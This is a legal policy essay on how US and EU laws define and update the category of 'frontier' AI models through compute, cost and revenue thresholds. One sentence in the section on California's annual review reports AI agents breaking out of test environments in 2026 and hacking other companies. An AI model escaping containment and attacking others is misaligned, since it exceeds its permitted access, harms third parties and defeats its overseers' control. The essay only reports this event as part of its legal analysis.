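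A definition could instead refer directly to risk, which would let a law exclude a powerful model that can be shown to be harmless. Risk is even harder to measure than capability because it depends on who gets the model and what safeguards surround it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered models that performed well at dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons, even if the developer had added safeguards against misuse.

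The word "frontier" suggests novelty, which a legal definition can also use as a criterion. US chemicals law treats any substance missing from an official inventory as new and imposes extra requirements on it. A similar rule for AI would stop covering models once regulators understood them. It would be harder to apply, because an official can look up a chemical's formula in the inventory, but someone would have to judge whether a new model was familiar enough.

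Deployment is easier to observe. The EU Act lets the Commission consider how many users a model has, which makes sense for harms that grow with that number. But the number is available only after release, and it doesn't help assess a model that its developer uses only internally.

Finally, a law can apply only to developers above a certain size, measured by revenue or spending. Both figures appear in company accounts, and a threshold on either exempts start-ups and universities. However, a small company that builds a dangerous system is also exempt.

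### From the executive order to SB 1047

The 2023 executive order had two definitions. The main one required a model to have at least tens of billions of parameters and to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order used a simpler test for the duty to report to the government until the Commerce Department could write its own. This test covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data were mainly biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second, which at full speed would reach 10^26 in under twelve days. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

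California's SB 1047 had two versions in 2024. The one the state Senate passed in May covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The sponsors added this second test because they expected developers to need less compute over time for the same performance. The test would have been awkward to apply. According to Bullock and colleagues, the most capable models of 2024 had used no more than 5 × 10^25 operations, so a court would have had to imagine how well a model that nobody had yet built would have performed.

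After industry objected, the final version replaced the capability test with a cost test. Training a model had to take more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The cost test made no difference at the time, because any training run that large cost more than $100 million, but computing gets cheaper. If a run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs $160 million and prices then halve, the same run will cost $80 million, and the law will not cover the resulting model, even though it is just as capable.

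Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 training operations. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents, which makes the two decisions easier to reconcile.

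### One model under different laws

Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together and then by six gives 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. Suppose also that better data and methods let the model outperform several 2025 models that used more than twice as much compute.

| Text | Models it covers | Does it cover the example? |
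|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked), main definition | Large, general models that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk | Only if it performs well at such tasks |
| The same order, reporting test | Above 10^26, or above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | No |
| SB 1047, May 2024 | Above 10^26, **or** enough compute to expect the performance of a 2024 model above 10^26 | Probably |
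| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | Above 10^26 **and** over $100 million; or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 **and** over $10 million | No |
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25; **or** designated by the Commission | Yes, by presumption |
| New York's RAISE Act as passed in 2025 (since replaced) | Above 10^26 **and** over $100 million; or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Only if distilled from such a model |
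| SB 53 (in force) and the amended RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Foundation models above 10^26, counting later training | Not yet |

A law that joins two tests with "or" covers any model that meets either one, so adding a test can widen its coverage but never narrow it. Joining the tests with "and" has the opposite effect, because a model must meet both. The May version of SB 1047 used "or" and could cover models below the compute threshold, while the final version used "and" and exempted some models above it. The choice depends on whether drafters worry more about missing a dangerous model, which favors "or", or about burdening a harmless one, which favors "and".

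Even under the May version, the company could have argued that its model was good because of its data, and that nobody would have predicted this from 9 × 10^25 operations. The definition depended on the performance one could expect from the quantity of computing power, not on how well the model actually performed. A court would probably have rejected the argument, since the alternative was meant for models that achieve more with less computing power, but the wording did not rule it out.

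The EU Act covers the model because 9 × 10^25 is nine times its threshold. Exceeding the threshold creates a rebuttable presumption that a model meets the legal test of having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of its data, its benchmark results and its number of users. Because the threshold stays fixed until somebody changes it, a model that was impressive in 2024 is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities years after better ones have overtaken it, even though the test itself changes with the state of the art.

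SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the computing power used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ...". Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for good results. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the law's threshold of 10^26 for a frontier model.

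This rule could have covered start-ups that slightly modify somebody else's huge model, because the original training run counts towards their total. SB 53 appears to avoid that by defining a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A start-up doing a small amount of fine-tuning does not meet the second condition.

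### How New York changed its mind

New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in June 2025. It combined compute and cost thresholds, as the final SB 1047 had, but also covered distilled models. In distillation, a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The smaller model may need far less compute, so a compute threshold alone can miss it. The original act would have applied if the company in the example had spent more than $5 million on computing to train its model on the answers of a larger covered model.

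Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), copies California's definitions of a foundation model, a frontier model and a frontier developer, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

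Companies now have one definition to learn instead of two, but the amendment removed New York's rule on distillation. It also changed which companies count as large developers. The original act covered anyone who had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. The amended act, like SB 53, reserves its main duties for a developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing would have been a large developer under the original act but no longer is. It must still report serious incidents and publish basic information about any frontier model it releases.

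SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act also define a "model weight" as a number that training adjusts and that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Weights have been hard to classify under copyright law, but the legislatures could define them briefly because they only wanted companies to guard the weights and did not need to decide whether they are instructions or who their author is.

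### The proposals in Congress

Illinois has also enacted a frontier law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but Congress has not yet passed one. A 2025 federal bill defined an "advanced artificial intelligence system" solely by whether its training used more than 10^26 operations (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan used most of California's wording in the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill likewise defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training. For "artificial intelligence", it refers to the definition in the federal act of 2020, which mentions predictions, recommendations and decisions but not content.

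The bill sorts developers by revenue and spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, and it would need assessments by independent, government-licensed organisations. A developer must meet both tests for a category, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned only $40 million would be in neither. The spending test excludes a supermarket chain with enormous revenue and a small AI team, which California's revenue test would treat as large if the team ever trained a frontier model.

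Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two stronger proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

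A definition that is good enough for SB 53 may not be good enough for a licensing law. If SB 53 covers a harmless model, the developer has to publish some unnecessary documents, whereas a licensing law would make it wait for permission to sell the model. Companies would also have more reason to stay just below a threshold, as Nvidia did when it designed chips for China. Few companies would hold back a valuable model to avoid writing a transparency report, but some might stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid a delay of several months.

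### How quickly the lines are ageing

*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) reports counts by the research group Epoch AI. By June 2025, at least 30 models had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and only a handful were thought to have passed California's threshold of 10^26. By 2030, 357 models are forecast to be above the EU's threshold and 239 above California's. Two-thirds of the models covered by the EU's threshold would then also be covered by California's, so the choice between them would matter much less than it does now.

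Sexton counted seven models at the frontier in May 2026. That number stays small because each new model displaces an older one, while the number of models above a fixed threshold only grows. If the 2030 forecast is roughly right, most of the 239 models that meet the American legal definition of "frontier" will not be at the frontier. The revenue thresholds for developers will reduce the compliance burden, since many of those models will come from smaller companies or from companies that already have to comply.

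The compute thresholds are also becoming too high. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that, every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute would. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a tenth in about two and a half years. What took 10^26 operations in September 2024 would take 10^25 by the spring of 2027, and a model that California would once have covered would fall below its threshold. The estimate is several years old and the pace may have changed since, but it would have to slow a great deal to eliminate the problem.

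A fixed threshold can cover models it should not and miss models it should, and legislators cannot correct both faults by moving it. If they want to cover the most advanced models, whose abilities nobody yet understands, they should raise the threshold as training runs grow. They should lower it as methods improve if they want to cover every model able to help somebody make a biological weapon. SB 53 serves the first aim, since it requires officials to recommend changes that keep the definition at the frontier. The May version of SB 1047 served the second by permanently tying its alternative test to 2024 performance levels. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is inconsistent, because it requires the regulator to cover models that present catastrophic risk and to consider improvements in efficiency, but allows the regulator only to raise the threshold.

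### Ability that training compute does not measure

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, objects that frontier laws assume models improve mainly because developers put more compute and data into pretraining. By early 2025 there were reports that this approach was bringing smaller gains, partly because good training text was running out, although researchers disagreed. Meanwhile developers were getting better results from "reasoning" models, which generate a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. If progress comes increasingly from such methods, regulators will learn less about what a model can do from a count of its training operations.

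SB 53, which came later, partly addresses this by counting the computing used for reinforcement learning, which is largely how developers produce reasoning models. It does not clearly count the computing that a model uses while answering. A company can improve results by letting the same model work on a question for an hour instead of a minute, or by having it produce a hundred solutions and choosing the best, and neither adds to the training total. Counting this use would be complicated because it varies by customer. The same model might use very little computing for one person's recipe and an enormous amount for another's search for software flaws.

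Caputo also notes that the EU's rules apply to a "model", while the risk may come from a system or agent built around it. Similarly, Adams and colleagues point out that SB 53 may not cover the software that gives a model tools, directs requests to different models or filters their output. Several small models could together do things that none can do alone, even though each falls below the threshold. The drafters' choice of the model was practical, since the amount of training behind a model can be measured.

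### A filter or a test of danger

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", to be followed by tests of what the model can do. Such a filter may flag some harmless models, provided the tests can clear them with little effort. The paper also argues that training a leading model requires so much money and specialised hardware that a high threshold exempts nearly all academics and small companies.

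It adds that abilities can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, but performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations and then kept improving. Some researchers think such jumps come from the scoring, because a test that accepts only perfect answers hides gradual progress. Defenders of the claim reply that perfect answers are often what matters. Either way, a developer cannot be sure before training which dangerous abilities a model will have. This is a good reason to use some other measure to choose which models to test, but not to be confident in any particular threshold, since the next jump could come below it.

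Sexton accepts compute as a workable proxy for now but wants definitions that are "dynamic and, ideally, capability-based", and praises the EU for letting officials designate models by what they can do. Caputo doubts that this power will matter much in practice. The EU's AI Office has too few staff to evaluate every general-purpose model, so it needs a way to choose which to examine, and the only clear cutoff in the text is 10^25 operations. If he is right, officials will usually rely on the compute presumption and only occasionally on the capability test. They could still use that test to designate a powerful, openly released model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the cutoff, which Californian officials could not do.

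California's legislature has written that any future definition should be simple, let developers tell before training whether the law will apply to them, and let outsiders verify the answer. Compute does better than capability on all three criteria. Developer size does well too, since a company usually knows its revenue and auditors can check it. Regulating developers also avoids having to decide which of a company's many models and agents is dangerous.

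Thresholds based on company size and compute both miss a dangerous model that a small company builds with little compute. Requiring a developer to meet both, as SB 53 does for its main duties, widens that gap. The legislature acknowledged in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk", and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

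## How a definition is updated after enactment

A legislature that puts a figure such as 10^26 operations into a statute can change the figure later or give an agency or minister statutory authority to do so. This authority, called delegated power, may cover a single number or the whole definition.

### Amendment by the legislature

Legislators can change anything in their own statute, and courts have few grounds for setting the change aside. How long this takes varies widely. New York replaced the RAISE Act's definitions about three months after the governor signed it, because she had signed on the understanding that they would be replaced. The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amended it less than eight months after the Commission proposed the changes. Legislators amended the Act before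 all of it applied, since it will not take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

Congress is usually slower. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, warns that updating a federal law can take years "even when there is a general agreement on the need for a change". The 180-day rule for stored email, for example, stayed in force after the House voted unanimously to remove it. ARI thinks California can probably keep its frontier law current because its legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, but that the same text would become outdated as a federal statute.

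A legislature that acts quickly may still leave a numerical threshold unchanged. European lawmakers considered amendments to the AI Act in 2026 but kept its threshold of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk, possibly because the Commission already had the power to change it.

### Delegated power over a number

Article 51(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, requires the Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary for it "to reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission may also add benchmarks and other indicators. It makes these changes by delegated act, a measure that changes part of a law without the full legislative process. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this period by another three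 months. An objection from either stops the change.

The threshold was still 10^25 in the text on 27 July 2026. The Commission has a duty to act "when necessary", but it also decides when action is necessary. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported, citing an internal note, that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and national governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

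California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required the Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. The agency could have changed the compute thresholds for training and fine-tuning, but changing the $100 million cost threshold would have required a new statute.

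This would have made the power much more useful for raising the threshold than for lowering it. If better methods had let developers build dangerous models with 10^25 operations, the agency could have lowered the compute figure to match. But training at that scale would probably have cost far less than $100 million, so the law still would not have covered those models. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two lawyers at LawAI, say in their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, that the final bill had no updating mechanism except an adjustment for inflation. That is a fair description of the cost floor, but it is wrong about the compute figures, which the agency could have changed.

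### Delegated power over the definition, and placeholders

Sometimes a legislature lets an agency decide what a word covers. Under American pesticide law, for instance, a "pest" includes any organism that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency declares to be one (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023, *Defining “Frontier AI”*). President Biden's 2023 order on AI gave the Commerce Department similar freedom by telling it to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions that would make a model reportable. The department could have replaced compute with another measure, whereas the agency under SB 1047 could only have changed the figures.

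The order's test of 10^26 operations was to apply only until the department finished its own rule. The department proposed one in September 2024 but had not completed it when President Trump revoked the order, including the test, the following January. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted the same figure, although Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds "no strong technical basis" for it.

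A drafter who uses a placeholder has to decide what happens if nobody replaces it. SB 1047 provided that its original figures would stay in force until the agency adopted new ones. This avoids a gap in which the law covers nothing, but it also lets an agency keep an outdated number by missing its deadline.

### How an American agency changes a rule

A federal agency with delegated power cannot just announce a new number. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires it to take these steps:

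1. Publish the proposed change in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal.
2. Give the public time to comment.
3. Consider the comments and respond to them.
4. Publish the final rule.
5. Wait at least 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect.

If the rule is economically significant, a White House office called OIRA also reviews its costs and benefits, which typically adds several months. Van Arsdale and Frazier report agency estimates of six months to over four years for the whole process. The average is about a year and a half at the Department of Transportation and three and a half years at the Food and Drug Administration, though a minor change to a definition might take less time.

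Those are long periods for a compute threshold. If algorithms keep improving at the pace LawAI's paper on thresholds cites, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a quarter in a year and a half and to about a twenty-fifth in three and a half years. A threshold that was right when the agency started work could be badly wrong by the time it took effect.

The main exception is for "good cause", which lets an agency skip the comments, the waiting period or both if they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Emergencies can qualify, and sometimes so can routine decisions that would be useless if they came late. Van Arsdale and Frazier cite a 1992 case about an agency that had relied on the exception for decades to set weekly limits on sales of farm produce, because it could not predict the weather and the market more than a month ahead. A regulator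 of frontier models might make a similar argument about algorithms, but it would probably be weaker because algorithms do not change every week.

Congress can also shorten the process in the statute. It can limit the comment period, exempt a rule from OIRA's review, or authorise an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency receives comments. A deadline alone does not excuse an agency from the usual steps, but a very tight one may count as good cause for skipping them. Other agencies might not be able to revise their rules as quickly as the Commerce Department revised its chip rules in October 2023, because Congress has exempted export controls from most of these requirements.

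### Guidance, and what *Loper Bright* changed

An agency can respond quickly by publishing guidance on how it reads the existing definition. The European Commission did this in 2025 when it suggested 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a number that is not in the AI Act. Guidance is also easy to withdraw. Britain's patent office told examiners in 2023 to stop treating neural networks as programs, then reversed the instruction within a year when a higher court disagreed. But guidance does not bind the courts, so a company that relies on it may still lose its case.

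Until 2024, American courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have preferred another. This doctrine was called *Chevron* deference. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates it with a dispute over electric motors. A federal energy statute defines "small electric motor", but not in enough detail to settle every case. In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule applying the term to motors of between 0.25 and 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that a motor of more than 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. In 2011 a federal court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous on this point and the department's reading reasonable.

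The Supreme Court abolished *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. A court hearing the motor case today would choose the better of the department's and the manufacturers' readings, giving the department's view weight only as far as it was persuasive. The department could still argue that Congress had implicitly let it define the term by telling it to set efficiency standards for these motors, but that argument would be less likely to succeed than the one that won in 2011.

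*Loper Bright* did not take away powers that Congress expressly grants to agencies. If a statute tells an agency to define "frontier model", the agency's definition has legal force, and a court asks whether the agency stayed within its power and reasoned properly. Justice Kagan, dissenting, warned that judges would now decide "what rules are going to constrain the development of A.I." According to LawAI's paper, she probably overstated the effect on AI, because Congress can avoid the problem by granting such powers explicitly.

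Legislators find it harder to be explicit about a problem nobody has foreseen. Suppose Congress enacted the May 2024 version of SB 1047, with its comparison to 2024 performance, but didn't say who should work out the equivalent compute figure for 2030. An agency that published one would be offering only its own interpretation, and a developer just above that figure could ask a court to ignore it. Agencies that expect such lawsuits may choose more cautious definitions from the start.

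### How much Congress can hand over

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its power to legislate, but it may let an agency make rules if the statute supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The test is easy to meet, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing it only in two 1935 cases, both about New Deal laws. In a 2019 dissent, Justice Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and leave agencies to fill in the details. The Court kept the existing test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), when it voted six to three, with Gorsuch again dissenting, to uphold the charges that telephone companies pay to subsidise service for rural areas and poor households. A statute that lets an agency reset a compute threshold for a stated purpose should therefore survive a nondelegation challenge.

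The major questions doctrine is a bigger threat to a broad power, because it requires "clear congressional authorization" before an agency can claim authority over a matter of great economic or political significance. The Court first named the doctrine in 2022, when it rejected a rule on carbon dioxide from power stations. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), it held, six to three, that an emergency powers statute did not let the President impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so the doctrine's reach is still disputed.

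LawAI's paper gives a hypothetical example of how the doctrine could affect a definition of frontier models. Congress sets up a licensing system and lets the Commerce Department define and update the technical conditions for it. For ten years the department uses a compute threshold. Then somebody invents a system that reaches the highest capabilities with little training compute, and the department adds a capability test to cover it. The industry building such systems could argue that Congress never clearly authorised this, and a court inclined against regulation might agree, even though the statute's wording was broad enough to allow the test.

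A power to change only the compute figure would avoid that lawsuit but would not help with the new system. Congress could reduce the difficulty by listing other measures in the statute that an agency may adopt, such as benchmark results or the amount of computing a model uses to answer, though this works only for measures Congress has already thought of.

### Annual review in California

Only the legislature can change the definitions in SB 53. Earlier drafts would have let California's Attorney General change them by regulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. An Assembly analysis from September 2025 records that legislators replaced this power with an annual report.

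California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.14 requires the Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must take account of thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition as far as is consistent with the statute's purposes. The legislature does not have to act or vote on the recommendations.

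The first report is due on 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology accepted comments through its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* until the end of May 2026. In August, the State of California's official list of these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed. If legislators accepted a recommendation and passed a bill in 2027, the change would normally take effect on 1 January 2028. New York and Illinois copied California's wording into their own statutes, so the definitions would start to differ unless those states amended theirs too.

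| Change to the law | SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| New compute figure | Agency, by regulation | Legislature, after an annual report | Commission, by delegated act |
| New cost or revenue figure | Legislature, apart from inflation | Legislature, after an annual report | The test for systemic risk has none |
| A measure other than compute | Legislature | Legislature | Commission can add benchmarks, but only legislators can drop compute |

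The first SB 53 definition to cause public concern, "critical safety incident", is outside the three that the department reviews. Developers must report such incidents, but the loss of control of a model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. When AI agents broke out of test environments in 2026 and hacked other companies, nobody was physically hurt. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, therefore gave officials less than two months to consider widening the definition to cover such cases. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would still have to enact them.

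Scheduled reviews are more useful for numbers that everyone expects to become outdated than for definitions whose weaknesses appear only when something goes wrong. Legislators cannot easily predict which definitions those will be.

### Control and certainty

The main objection to easy updating is that it lets officials decide whom a law covers after elected legislators have voted on it. Another is that a company may plan a training run that takes months and costs hundreds of millions of dollars, then find that the rules have changed. Arnold and Bernardo, who favour updating, take both worries seriously and add that a state agency may lack the expertise to update a definition well.

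They propose to limit the power without removing it. Reviews should follow a predictable timetable, with notice and a chance to comment. The statute should name a competent agency, fund it, and list the evidence it must consider. It should also contain a purpose clause that limits future changes to certain models, such as those that are the most advanced so far in at least one field or that substantially increase a particular risk. This would prevent the agency from using a law about catastrophes to regulate everyday chatbots.

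Procedural safeguards on updating a definition have a mixed record. Congress required a report and a six-month wait before the President could raise the notification threshold for exporting fast computers, but neither prevented poorly justified increases. A duty to consider evidence may achieve little unless someone can reject a change that the evidence does not support. The European Parliament and the Council can do this with a delegated act.

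A law's coverage can change even when the number in its definition stays fixed. No model on the market had passed 10^26 operations when the figure first appeared in Biden's order. Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, according to Maldonado. If Epoch AI's forecasts are right, SB 53 will go from covering a handful of models to covering hundreds by 2030 without legislators voting to expand it. Keeping the number fixed has the advantage that companies know it in advance, but it gives legislators no more control over the law's coverage than delegating the decision would.

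Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to maintain a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Congress has tied statutes to changing standards before. Its definition of "drug" refers to the United States Pharmacopoeia, which experts keep revising, and it required regulators to incorporate future revisions of an industry toy safety standard. But a toy maker can check a design against the current standard before production, whereas an AI developer might not know whether a capability-based definition covered its model until it had paid for training.
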